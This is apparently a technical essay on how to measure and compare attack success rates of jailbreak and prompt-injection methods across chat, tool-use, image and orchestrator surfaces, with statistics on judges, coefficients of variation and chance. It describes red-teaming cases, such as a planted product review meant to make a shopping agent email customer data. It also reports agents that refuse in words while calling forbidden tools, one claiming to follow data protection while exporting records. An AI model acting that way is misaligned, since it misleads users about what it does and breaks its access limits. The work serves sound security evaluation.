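Disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is right, so Erez and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.2, check the replies in the 22 unstable categories. Garak's judges agreed with GPT-5.2 72% of the time, and Grok agreed 89% of the time. Garak's judge agreed on 99% of replies in one category but only 2% in the Misleading category, and it did better than Grok in four of the 22. Replacing every Garak judge with Grok added $5.25 to the cost of a scan, so cost is little reason to keep a judge that rarely agrees with GPT-5.2.

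These accuracy figures depend on treating GPT-5.2 as correct. The first author labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with it on 93% of them. This is reassuring, but one person's labels for 200 replies across 25 categories provide little evidence about any single category. Most of the model's errors were false positives. For example, in tests that asked for encoded text, it sometimes accepted a partial decoding as a full one.

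Erez and colleagues also say that reported rates can vary by up to 33 points either way. They took this figure from the share of replies on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed. A rate would move that far only if all the disagreements went in the same direction, so 33 points is an upper limit.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models under several attacks. Judge accuracy depended on the attack and the target. On plain harmful requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and up to 58% for a larger Gemma model.

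The paper's main claim, that judges do little better than a coin flip, needs some care because people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and the main accuracy tests used equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses from what remained. Judges would surely look better on all of a target's responses. Because of this selection, the labels can reveal false positives but not successes that the first judge missed.

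Even so, false positives changed the ranking in one comparison. Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 small random variations of a request, had the highest success rate before a correction for false positives and the lowest after it. Methods that rely on many tries are more prone to this error because the judge has more chances to mark a failed try as a success.

The choice of judge can also change which target appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test in which a jailbreak's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when a rule-based judge scored the responses, but 64% and 36% when ChatGPT did.

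Neither Erez and colleagues nor *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared attack surfaces. But if a judge's errors change this much between kinds of attack that all arrive through the prompt, they may well also change between judging a chat reply and judging an agent's record of a task.

### Words, tool calls and effects

Testers often score attacks on chat with a text judge, which evaluates what was written, and attacks on agents with a check of tool calls, which shows what the agent tried to do. The two surfaces therefore have different criteria for success.

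Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, scored the same runs in both ways. They gave six models mock tools for regulated work, such as querying patient records, and asked for data the user should not have. They used fixed rules to flag forbidden tool calls and separate text patterns to detect refusals in the final reply, and they searched for personal data that had been planted in the tools' output. In one example, one model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols while it queried and exported the forbidden records.

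The figures below are for GPT-5.2 when its system prompt encouraged it to use tools. The middle one is a calculation from their counts.

| Rule for a successful attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The model attempted a forbidden tool call | 84% |
| The final reply lacked a refusal or contained planted personal data | about 65% |
| The model attempted a forbidden call and the reply contained planted personal data | 54% |

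A third of these runs had a safeguard that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data. This safeguard lowered the last figure but didn't affect the first, because the rules scored each call before the safeguard acted.

No fixed factor converts success rates between these rules. GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 runs, but it also attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). For Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the same kind of prompt, the share was 7%. Telling the models to check authorisation before calling a tool made these mixed cases rarer, but 219 remained across the six models.

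Later papers report similar results. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models with 2,304 prompts and found unsafe tool behaviour in up to 66% of the requests that a model had refused in chat. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reproduced the mismatch in open-weight models, which sometimes declined a request in words after already making the tool call.

Checking tool calls has its own weaknesses as a way to judge whether an attack succeeded. Cartagena and Teixeira's rules flagged 3.8% of runs in which the user had made a legitimate request. The figure was 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.2, which tended to fetch more than it needed. Their rules also count an attempt as a success even if a safeguard stops it. *EvoRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for workplace agents, counts an attack as successful only when evidence confirms that the intended effect occurred.

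The best goal for comparing surfaces is one the tester can verify in the same way on all of them, such as a confidential figure reaching the attacker. Goals such as making a model write dangerous instructions don't allow this, because the text itself is the harm and there is no later effect to check. Those goals probably belong in a separate table.

### Resisted, or never delivered

GreyZone, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, records timeouts and failed deliveries separately from completed runs and does not count them as resistance.

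The distinction matters most on indirect surfaces, where an attack has more steps that can go wrong than in a chat window, where the message arrives as soon as the red-teaming tool sends it. In one GreyZone scenario, the attacker is a seller in an online shop who can post a product review. A customer's agent is asked to read reviews and summarise recent orders, and the seller wants it to email them the customer's data. The tool must write the review, the shop must accept and display it, and the agent must open it before the attack can test the agent's resistance.

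If the tester records whether the agent encountered the attack, the success rate splits into two parts:

ASR = share of attacks encountered × success rate among those encountered

Suppose the agent opens half of the planted emails and obeys 60% of those, and reads every chat message but obeys only 30%. Both surfaces have a success rate of 30%, so the coefficient of variation (CV) is 0, but the agent is twice as likely to obey an email it has read as a chat message. If a defender made the agent better at finding relevant emails, the email success rate could double even though the agent was no more likely to obey the emails it read.

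Whether a failed trial belongs in the denominator depends on where the failure happened. If a spam filter removed the email, the trial counts as a failed attack because the filter is part of the target. If the tester's own connection to the mailbox crashed, the trial provides no evidence about the method or the target, and the tester should run it again. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, records whether the attacker's goal was met and, separately, whether the agent took the intermediate step of clicking on the planted prompt to act.

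### Why the tool shouldn't mark its own work

Red-teaming tools usually judge their own attacks, each by its own standard. If a team compared four tools by their own reports, the most lenient one could rank first without finding anything the others missed. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by using separate checking programs, and GreyZone also stores each tool's own verdict so that evaluators can look for disagreements.

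These programs look for a specific change. In a scenario about unauthorised refunds, the program checks for payments newly marked as refunded during a task that didn't call for refunds. Planting an attack can itself create records, so in GreyZone's banking application the program takes its baseline after the attacker has planted the content, to avoid counting those records as the agent's actions. In *ANGLER*, a program similarly confirms before each run that the attacker's goal is not already satisfied.

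Even with an independent check, someone has to decide what counts as a success. In the failed Letta Code trial, the agent offered the length of the access key and part of its hash (a string computed from the key), and neither counted as a success. Someone concerned about partial leaks would want a different rule.

GreyZone is a good example of how to set up a fair comparison, but its two trials with one tool aren't enough to show how much the tools' own verdicts differ from the independent ones.

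### What to hold fixed and what to log

Before the first attack, evaluators should settle the following for every cell in the table.

| Hold fixed | What could explain a gap otherwise |
|---|---|
| The target, with its prompts, tools and defences | One surface had a weaker system behind it |
| The attack goals | One surface had easier goals |
| The number of attempts, and what counts as one | One surface allowed more tries |
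| The rule for combining attempts into a verdict | One column shows the best try and another a single try |
| The definition of success | One column counts words and another counts effects |
| The state at the start of each run | An earlier attack left something behind |

The definition of success has to be the same on every surface, but the judge can differ. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a system deployed in Canada, where evaluators would need one definition of toxic speech but separate procedures for English and French. Similarly, a program might search outgoing emails for a secret while a person checks whether the secret appears in an image. Evaluators need the judge's true positive rate and false positive rate on each surface. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting judge performance separately by target and method, and a table like this one also needs it by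 surface.

Some things can't be equal, such as the feedback an attacker gets in a chat. The table should say so beside the affected column.

Good logs allow others to repair some of the choices later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case studies because the existing records were not detailed enough to reanalyse. For every attempt, including the failures, evaluators should keep:

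- the goal, the surface, the payload and the attempt number
- whether the run finished, timed out or crashed
- whether the payload was delivered and whether the agent encountered it
- the agent's full reply and its tool calls
- the relevant state before and after the run
- the judge's verdict, the red-teaming tool's own verdict and any human label

With these records, unlike a table of only final percentages, another researcher can recalculate a row for one attempt instead of 50, or replace the judge, without attacking the target again.

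## Calculating the variation across surfaces

Suppose a method achieves 20%, 40% and 60% of its attack goals on three surfaces. Its mean success rate is 40%, and there are three usual ways to measure how far the individual rates vary:

- The range is the highest rate minus the lowest, here 40 percentage points.
- The standard deviation is roughly a typical distance from the mean. The three rates differ from the mean by −20, 0 and 20 points, and the squares of those differences add up to 800. Dividing by 2, one less than the number of surfaces, gives 400, and the square root of that is 20 points.
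- The CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, here 20 ÷ 40, or 0.50.

The range suits a defender who wants to know the most that the choice of surface could matter. It depends only on the highest and lowest rates, and adding another surface can widen it but never narrow it. The standard deviation uses every rate and, like the range, is in percentage points.

The CV is for comparing methods whose overall success differs. A standard deviation of 10 points is minor for a method that averages 80% but large for one that averages 12%. If every rate in the example halved, the standard deviation would also halve, but the CV would still be 0.50. If every rate rose by 20 points, the standard deviation would stay at 20 points and the CV would fall to 0.33. *Note on the coefficient of variation properties* (Santos and Dias, 2021) proves both properties in general.

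Calculating the standard deviation also requires choosing a divisor. Dividing by n, the number of surfaces, gives the variation across the surfaces tested, while dividing by n − 1 estimates the variation across the wider set of surfaces they were sampled from. The n − 1 result is always larger, by 41% with two surfaces but only 15% with four. The choice therefore affects any comparison between methods tested on different numbers of surfaces, including the best-known comparison.

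### How the MIRROR comparison worked

Singh and colleagues tested their method, MIRROR, on an assistant called GeneralRAG. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up material and uses it to write an answer. GeneralRAG also accepts images, and its orchestrator, a language model, decides which tools to call. The comparison covers four surfaces:

- Poisoned text: the assistant's context contains a malicious passage, as if it had retrieved one.
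- Image: the attacker puts instructions in a picture that the assistant reads.
- Direct query: the attack is in the user's message, with no retrieved material involved.
- Orchestrator: the attacker tries to make the assistant choose an unauthorised tool or give a tool unauthorised inputs.

MIRROR starts from a store of earlier successful attacks and develops new ones by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible revisions and spends more effort on the branches that have scored well. A filter rejects any candidate that matches a known attack, ignoring spacing, capitalization and punctuation. During the search, MIRROR can try candidates on a simulator (a language model standing in for the target), but an attack counts as successful only if it works on the real target.

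Five other methods ran on poisoned text and direct queries. Open-loop prompting writes a fresh prompt for each query. Prior sampling draws on the same store of attacks as MIRROR but without the filter. PAIR and TAP both refine attacks with a language model, and the fifth method is a version of GCG. Three specialized methods ran on one surface each. Text overlay and hidden-pixel attacks ran on images, and Toolflip ran on the orchestrator.

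A case is one attack goal on one surface. Each surface had 100 cases, except images, which had 25. Each method could query the real target up to eight times per case, or up to five times on images. The success rates and CVs below are the published ones.

| Method | Poisoned text | Image | Direct query | Orchestrator | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR | 47% | 76% | 31% | 97% | 0.47 |
| Open-loop prompting | 63% | not run | 24% | not run | 0.64 |
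| Prior sampling | 58% | not run | 20% | not run | 0.69 |
| PAIR | 77% | not run | 3% | not run | 1.31 |
| GCG | 79% | not run | 1% | not run | 1.38 |
| TAP | 72% | not run | 0% | not run | 1.41 |
| Text overlay | not run | 52% | not run | not run | none |
| Hidden pixels | not run | 32% | not run | not run | none |
| Toolflip | not run | not run | not run | 86% | none |

Singh and colleagues conclude that MIRROR has the lowest variation across surfaces. They calculated each method's CV over the surfaces on which it ran, so MIRROR's CV covers four surfaces and the others cover two each.

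### Reproducing the published figures

MIRROR's mean is (47 + 76 + 31 + 97) ÷ 4, or 62.75%.

| Surface | Success rate | Difference from the mean | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned text | 47 | −15.75 | 248.06 |
| Image | 76 | 13.25 | 175.56 |
| Direct query | 31 | −31.75 | 1,008.06 |
| Orchestrator | 97 | 34.25 | 1,173.06 |

The squares add up to 2,604.75 before rounding. Dividing by 3 gives 868.25, the square root is 29.5 points, and 29.5 ÷ 62.75 is 0.47, as published. Dividing the sum by 4 instead of 3 would have given 0.41.

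GCG's rates of 79% and 1% have a mean of 40%, so each differs from it by 39 points. The squared differences add up to 3,042. Dividing by 1 and taking the square root gives 55.2 points, and 55.2 ÷ 40 is 1.38, which again matches the published figure. Dividing by 2 would have given 0.98. Singh and colleagues therefore used n − 1, which also reproduces the figures for PAIR, TAP and prior sampling. Open-loop prompting comes to 0.634, which rounds to 0.63 rather than the published 0.64. With 100 cases per surface, the success rates are exact whole percentages, so this is presumably a rounding error.

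Dividing by n instead shrinks MIRROR's lead over open-loop prompting from 0.16 to 0.04. MIRROR still comes first at 0.41, followed by open-loop prompting at 0.45 and prior sampling at 0.49. There is a fair argument for dividing by n, because the four surfaces are a fixed list, not a random sample from a larger one.

A CV needs results from at least two surfaces, so it can't be used for the specialists, which were tested on only one. With a divisor of n − 1, their CV is undefined because the calculation divides zero by zero. If the divisor is n instead, their CV is zero, which would rank Toolflip as the most consistent method in the table.

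### The highest possible value

Kvålseth (2017), in *Coefficient of variation*, criticizes the CV because it generally has no upper bound, which makes its values hard to interpret. The CV of success rates does have an upper bound, because success rates can't be negative, but that bound rises with the number of surfaces.

Let m be the mean of n success rates. The squared differences from the mean add up to the sum of the squared rates minus nm². Since no rate is negative, the sum of the squared rates can't exceed the square of their sum, which is (nm)². Therefore:

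sum of squared differences ≤ n²m² − nm² = n(n − 1)m²

Dividing by n − 1 and taking the square root shows that the standard deviation is at most √n × m, so

CV ≤ √n

The CV reaches this limit when every rate but one is zero. The limit is 1.41 for two surfaces, 1.73 for three and 2 for four. With a divisor of n, the limit is √(n − 1), which is 1 for two surfaces and 1.73 for four. TAP's 1.41 is therefore the worst possible score on two surfaces, but a method tested on four could have a higher CV.

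With two surfaces and success rates a and b, the whole calculation reduces to

CV = √2 × |a − b| ÷ (a + b)

If b is zero, a cancels out and the CV is always 1.41. TAP gets this score for achieving 72% of its goals on poisoned text and none through direct queries. A method that achieved 100% and 0%, or 1% and 0%, would get the same score.

The CV for two surfaces depends only on the ratio of the two rates. A method whose rate on one surface is twice its rate on the other has a CV of 0.47. MIRROR has the same CV, even though its best rate, 97%, is more than three times its worst, 31%. This is because MIRROR also has two middling results that lower its CV, which a method tested on only two surfaces can't have.

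A high mean also limits the CV, because no success rate can exceed 100%. The most uneven four rates with MIRROR's mean of 62.75% are 100%, 100%, 51% and 0%. Their CV is 0.76, so no method with a mean this high could have a four-surface CV near 2.

### Why dividing by the limit doesn't help

One apparent remedy is to divide each CV by its highest possible value, so every method scores between 0 and 1. Stuart Dodd proposed this correction in 1952. It gives MIRROR 0.23, open-loop prompting 0.45 and TAP 1.00, whichever divisor the standard deviation uses.

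Santos and Dias show that the correction introduces a new problem, because repeating every value in a dataset changes the score. For example, if a method has rates of 60% and 20% on two surfaces, splitting each surface into two that behave identically changes the method's score.

| Measure | 60%, 20% | 60%, 60%, 20%, 20% |
|---|---|---|
| CV, divisor n | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| CV, divisor n − 1 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
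| Dodd's corrected CV | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Only the CV with divisor n stays the same. The other two fall even though the method is no steadier, and Dodd's falls furthest. His correction would therefore exaggerate the advantage of a method tested on four surfaces over one tested on two. Even the CV with divisor n does not fully solve the problem, because real surfaces are seldom copies of each other and the extra ones may be unusually easy or hard.

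### Recalculating on the shared surfaces

Six of the methods share two surfaces, poisoned text and direct queries. The figures below come from applying the same arithmetic, with a divisor of n − 1, to the published success rates. Singh and colleagues did not publish these figures.

| Method | Mean | Range (points) | Standard deviation (points) | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR | 39% | 16 | 11.3 | 0.29 |
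| Open-loop prompting | 43.5% | 39 | 27.6 | 0.63 |
| Prior sampling | 39% | 38 | 26.9 | 0.69 |
| PAIR | 40% | 74 | 52.3 | 1.31 |
| GCG | 40% | 78 | 55.2 | 1.38 |
| TAP | 36% | 72 | 50.9 | 1.41 |

MIRROR still has the most even results across surfaces, and by a wider margin than in the published table. Its CV falls from 0.47 to 0.29 because the calculation no longer includes its two highest success rates, which had made it look less even in the published comparison.

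MIRROR averages 39%, compared with 43.5% for open-loop prompting, the simplest of the six methods. PAIR and GCG also average slightly more than MIRROR, though with 100 cases per surface, chance could easily account for a gap of a point or two. MIRROR has the highest success rate of the six on direct queries and the lowest on poisoned text, so part of its evenness comes from doing less well where the others did best. It was also the only method barred from reusing known attacks, which may have reduced its success on poisoned text.

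The recalculation leaves out half of MIRROR's results, including its 97% on the orchestrator. Those results would matter to a buyer who needs a tool for all four surfaces, because they are evidence of how widely MIRROR can be used and how well it works there. But they can't show that MIRROR varies less across surfaces than methods that were not tested on the same ones.

### Counting failures instead of successes

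A method that succeeds on 90% of goals on one surface and 95% on another seems very consistent, and its CV is about 0.04. If the same results are expressed as failure rates, they are 10% and 5%, and the CV is about 0.47. The standard deviation is 3.5 percentage points in both cases, but the CV divides it by the mean, which is 92.5% for the success rates and 7.5% for the failure rates.

Both versions are correct. The method succeeds almost equally often on the two surfaces, but it fails twice as often on the first. Someone choosing an attack method would naturally count successes, while someone using the same table to see how often the target resisted attack might count failures and reach the opposite conclusion about how consistent the results were.

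Health statisticians face the same problem when judging whether survey estimates are reliable. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, estimate that 0.5% of one group of American children had elevated blood pressure. The standard error, a measure of sampling uncertainty, was 0.29 percentage points, or 58.0% of the estimate. The estimate for children without elevated blood pressure, 99.5%, had the same standard error, but this was only 0.3% of the estimate. Parker and colleagues measured uncertainty in a single percentage rather than variation between several, but they also divided by an average that could be very small. Their standard uses both the absolute and relative widths of the confidence interval to reduce the effect of this small denominator.

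That approach is sensible for attack success rates as well, because the standard deviation has a weakness too. It can't be large when the mean is near 0% or 100%. Two rates with a mean of 50% can be up to 100 points apart, with a standard deviation of 70.7 points, but two rates with a mean of 5% or 95% can be at most 10 points apart, which limits the standard deviation to 7.1. A method that achieves 2% and 0% of its goals has the same standard deviation, 1.4 points, as one that achieves 100% and 98%, but the first is steady only because it hardly ever works. Their CVs, 1.41 and 0.01, clearly distinguish them, as do their means, 1% and 99%.

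### Another measure, from research on attack settings

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measure variation between settings of one attack rather than between surfaces. Researchers often publish the success rate for only one or a few settings, and Maple and colleagues wanted to know how far the best result overstates the typical one. Their variant sensitivity measure is

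(best rate − mean rate) ÷ best rate

PAIR was run against the model Mistral-7B with three prompt templates and one, two or three rounds of refinement, making nine combinations. The best combination succeeded on 69% of requests and the mean was 39.7%. Dividing the gap between them by the best rate gives a variation of 0.425. Bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target a code through examples and then sends the request in that code, reached 81% at its best setting on the same model. Its mean over 36 settings was 15.9%, which gives a variation of 0.803. The best rate was about five times the mean, so reporting only the 81% would have overstated the attack's typical performance.

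The same formula works for surfaces. It is easier to explain than the CV and useful when someone advertises a method by its best surface. But it ignores how the other rates are distributed. Rates of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% give 0.375, and so do rates of 80%, 40%, 40% and 40%, although their CVs are 0.52 and 0.40. Its maximum also depends on the number of surfaces, at 0.50 for two and 0.75 for four.

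Applying all these measures to the three steadiest methods in the MIRROR comparison shows how much the published ranking depends on using the CV. The CVs are the published values, and the other figures are again recalculated from the success rates.

| Measure | MIRROR, four surfaces | MIRROR, two shared surfaces | Open-loop prompting | Prior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range (points) | 66 | 16 | 39 | 38 |
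| Standard deviation (points) | 29.5 | 11.3 | 27.6 | 26.9 |
| CV of success rates | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| CV of failure rates | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| (Best − mean) ÷ best | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Across all four surfaces, MIRROR ranks first of the three methods by the CV of success rates and last by every other measure. Singh and colleagues describe the result as the lowest "cross-surface variance", but the variance, the square of the standard deviation, is higher for MIRROR than for either of the others. MIRROR's published CV is low mainly because its mean success rate is high.

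On the two shared surfaces, MIRROR ranks first by all five measures. The claim that it is steadier is therefore well supported for those surfaces, though the published figure of 0.47 was not the best evidence for it.

### Limits of the MIRROR comparison

Even the shared surfaces are less different than their names suggest. Each method varied the user's message on both direct queries and poisoned text. For poisoned text, Singh and colleagues first added a fixed malicious passage to the assistant's system prompt.

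The CV of 0.29 therefore shows only that MIRROR's messages lost less of their effect than the other methods' messages when the poisoned passage was absent. It does not show how well MIRROR would do if it had to write the passage, get it into a document collection and wait for the assistant to retrieve it. The poisoned-text attacks as tested also required control of what the user typed, so an attacker who could only plant documents could not have carried them out.

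The success rule also differed between surfaces. On poisoned text, images and direct queries, a language model sorted each response into one of five categories, with scores from 0 to 1. The threshold was 0.7 and the second-highest category scored 0.6, so only the top category, a successful jailbreak, counted. On the orchestrator, the assistant chose between two tools, document retrieval and web search, and a program checked whether it had issued an unauthorised tool decision. The tools never ran, so MIRROR's 97% is the share of cases in which the assistant made a bad decision, and it is unknown how many would have led to harm. Some of the 66-point gap between MIRROR's best and worst surfaces could come from this difference in rules.

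The smaller budget on images probably worked against MIRROR there.

Budgets within a column were equal only in queries to the real target. MIRROR could also run up to 24 simulations per search, or 16 on images, and Singh and colleagues did not count calls to the models that wrote and revised the attacks. But MIRROR's attacks had to succeed both during the search and when replayed, whereas most of the baselines, according to Singh and colleagues, query the target without a separate check. The extra computation favors MIRROR and the replay requirement favors the baselines, but the published table doesn't show which effect was larger.

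The GCG row gives results for a stand-in that searched for a suffix using only the eight permitted queries, without the target's gradients. Its success rates were 79% on poisoned text and 1% on direct queries, which gives a CV of 1.38. The original GCG might do better on direct queries against a model whose weights are available, and a few more successes there would lower the CV considerably. If the direct-query rate were 10% and the poisoned-text rate stayed at 79%, the CV would be 1.10.

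## Separating real differences between surfaces from chance

The success rates in the MIRROR comparison come from 25 or 100 attack goals per surface. A different set of goals would have produced slightly different rates, so part of the variation in every row is due to chance. A method could work equally well on every surface and still have a CV well above zero.

Suppose a method's true success rate on a surface is p, and the tester tries n independent goals. The standard error of the measured rate, meaning the standard deviation it would have over many repetitions of the test, is

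√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If a method's true success rate is 10% on every surface and it is tested on 25 goals per surface, its measured rates will typically vary by about 6 points, the standard error, which gives a CV of about 0.6. If the true rate is 80%, the chance variation is larger, at 8 points, but the CV is only about 0.1.

| True rate on every surface | Goals per surface | Standard deviation from chance (points) | CV from chance |
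|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 6 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 25 | 8 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 100 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 100 | 4 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 900 | 1 | 0.10 |

Chance alone therefore makes weak methods look less even across surfaces than strong ones. The weak method in the table needs 900 goals per surface to match the strong method's chance CV with 25.

### Subtracting the chance variation

When the goals on different surfaces are independent, the variance of the measured rates is, on average, the true variance between surfaces plus the variance from chance. An evaluator can estimate the second part and subtract it:

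1. Square the standard deviation of the measured rates, calculated with a divisor of one less than the number of surfaces.
2. Calculate p(1 − p) ÷ n for each cell, using the measured rate as p.
3. Average those values over the surfaces.
4. Subtract the average from the squared standard deviation, and take the square root of what remains.

MIRROR's four cells work out as follows.

| Surface | Success rate | Goals | Chance variance (squared points) |
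|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned text | 47% | 100 | 24.9 |
| Image | 76% | 25 | 73.0 |
| Direct query | 31% | 100 | 21.4 |
| Orchestrator | 97% | 100 | 2.9 |

The variance due to chance averages 30.5, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. The observed standard deviation is about 29.5 points, a variance of 868. Subtracting the chance variance leaves 838, or a standard deviation of 28.9 points, and the CV falls from 0.47 to 0.46. A chi-squared test of whether all four cells could share one rate gives 102, and chance alone would produce a value above 7.8 only 5% of the time. MIRROR's success rate therefore does differ between these surfaces.

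The correction matters much more for a weak method tested on few goals. Suppose such a method achieves 2, 3 and 5 of 25 goals on three surfaces, or 8%, 12% and 20%. Its CV is 0.46, almost the same as MIRROR's. But its observed variance is 37 and the average chance variance is 45, so subtracting gives a negative number. Evaluators normally report zero in that case, which means the test found no variation beyond chance. The true rates may still differ, because a test with 25 goals per surface could easily miss a difference of ten points.

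### Intervals and gaps between methods

A common 95% interval for a success rate extends 1.96 standard errors either side of it. This fails near 0% and 100%. TAP achieved none of its 100 direct-query goals, and the formula gives that result a standard error of zero, as though a further hundred goals were certain to fail too. The Wilson interval avoids the problem. With z = 1.96, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

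The Wilson interval for TAP's 0 of 100 runs from 0% to 3.7%. For MIRROR, it runs from 57% to 89% on images and from 91.5% to 99.0% on the orchestrator. Singh and colleagues put their Wilson intervals in a supplement, and the main table has only the percentages.

The standard error of the gap between two methods is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If there is no real difference between the methods, a gap of more than about two standard errors appears only 5% of the time. The table below compares MIRROR with open-loop prompting on the surfaces they share, and with the better of the specialists on the others. The calculations use the published rates and treat the two methods' results as independent.

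| Surface | MIRROR | Rival | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct query | 31% | Open-loop, 24% | 7 | 6.3 | 1.1 |
| Poisoned text | 47% | Open-loop, 63% | −16 | 6.9 | −2.3 |
| Image | 76% | Text overlay, 52% | 24 | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| Orchestrator | 97% | Toolflip, 86% | 11 | 3.9 | 2.8 |

MIRROR's lead on direct queries could be due to chance. Its 24-point lead on images, which Singh and colleagues report in their abstract, is less certain than its 11-point lead on the orchestrator because the image result is based on only 25 goals. On poisoned text, MIRROR's interval is 37.5% to 56.7% and open-loop prompting's is 53.2% to 71.8%. These intervals overlap even though the gap between the two methods is 2.3 standard errors, so checking for overlap is a poor test of whether a difference is real.

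Running several tests makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. A simple adjustment for four tests raises the threshold from about 2 standard errors to 2.5, and only the orchestrator gap exceeds it. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) adjusted for 37 comparisons between AI models. One gap, 61% against 79%, had a p-value of 0.009 before the adjustment, so chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. After the adjustment, the p-value was 0.052, and Erdem no longer counted the difference as significant.

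### Paired goals

Singh and colleagues gave every method on a surface the same fixed set of cases. When two methods attempt the same goals, the goals that both achieved or both missed say nothing about which method is better. McNemar's test uses only the others. If b is the number of goals that only the first method achieved, and c the number that only the second achieved, the gap in standard errors is roughly

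(b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

The published percentages give b − c but not b + c, so they don't determine how many standard errors separate the two methods. On poisoned text, open-loop prompting achieved 63 goals and MIRROR achieved 47. If open-loop prompting achieved every goal that MIRROR did, then b = 16, c = 0 and the gap is 4.0 standard errors. If the two methods overlapped as little as possible, then open-loop prompting alone achieved 53 goals (b = 53), MIRROR alone achieved 37 (c = 37), and the gap is 1.7 standard errors.

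The direct-query gap of seven goals could likewise be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.6 standard errors. At the upper end, MIRROR achieved every goal that open-loop prompting did and seven more. An exact test, which is better than the formula for such small numbers, gives that result a p-value of 0.016. A paired test might therefore detect a difference on direct queries that the unpaired test could not, and anyone with the results for each case could quickly run it.

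If a tester uses the same goals on every surface, a paired test can also compare one method's results across surfaces. The tester then needs to adjust the chance correction above, because its formula assumes that results on different surfaces are independent.

### Is one method steadier than another?

None of these tests shows whether MIRROR is steadier than open-loop prompting, because that requires comparing how much each method's success rate changes between surfaces. From poisoned text to direct queries, MIRROR's success rate falls by 16 percentage points and open-loop prompting's falls by 39. The difference between these falls is 23 points, or about 2.5 times its standard error of 9.4, which combines the uncertainty in all four success rates.

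The CVs support a similar conclusion with slightly less confidence. Converting the interval for each method's ratio of the two rates into an interval for its CV gives roughly 0.04 to 0.52 for MIRROR's 0.29, and roughly 0.40 to 0.83 for open-loop prompting's 0.63. On a log scale, the two methods' ratios differ by 2.1 standard errors. MIRROR is probably steadier on these surfaces, but with only 100 goals per cell, there is a lot of doubt about how much steadier.

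### More goals don't make up for few surfaces

The uncertainty discussed so far is within cells, and it shrinks as the researcher adds goals. A claim about surfaces in general is also uncertain because the researcher tested only a few surfaces, and adding goals doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

If the surfaces are a random sample from a wider set whose true success rates are normally distributed, the usual 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation across that set can be found by multiplying the estimated standard deviation by a lower and an upper factor. These factors depend only on the number of surfaces.

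| Surfaces sampled | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 times | 32 times |
| 4 | 0.57 times | 3.7 times |
| 10 | 0.69 times | 1.8 times |
| 30 | 0.80 times | 1.3 times |

The interval around MIRROR's standard deviation of 29.5 points runs from about 17 to 110. The upper limit is impossible, since rates between 0% and 100% can't have a standard deviation above 50 points across a large set of surfaces. The interval is only a rough guide because it assumes a normal distribution, which is unbounded, while success rates often cluster near 0% or 100%. It still shows that four surfaces provide little information about variation in a wider set.

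A common remedy is to use log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), which can take any value and stretches the ends of the scale. MIRROR's rates of 31%, 47%, 76% and 97% become −0.80, −0.12, 1.15 and 3.48, so the step from 76% to 97% is now larger than the step from 31% to 76%. A measured rate of 0% has no finite log-odds, so TAP's direct-query result would need special treatment.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) gives NIST's guidance on the same issue for benchmark questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, the guidance distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider intervals, and two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly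 in generalized accuracy. The same distinction applies to attack surfaces, which can be treated as a fixed list or as a sample from a wider population.

The distinction also applies to the attack goals. The variance formula p(1 − p) ÷ n treats them as a sample from a larger pool. Suppose that half of 100 fixed goals always succeed and the other half never do. Every run gives a success rate of exactly 50%, but the standard error, the square root of the formula, is 5 points. This is how much the rate would typically vary if each run used a new sample of goals. Measuring how much it varies on the same 100 goals requires repeated runs.

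### What repeated runs have found

In *AMT-X*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) ran one automated method three times, unchanged. The method holds a long conversation with its target, and each run covered the same 42 attacks, seven goals on each of six models. The share of attacks that produced complete and usable harmful detail was 66.7%, 69.0% and 78.6%.

A range of 12 points across the three runs is about what chance would produce. With 42 independent attacks and a true rate of 71.4%, the mean of the three runs, the standard error is 7.0 points, and the observed standard deviation was 6.3. Shen and colleagues say that three runs give only a rough bound on the variance, and they calculate no significance tests for single models or harm categories, which have at most seven attacks each.

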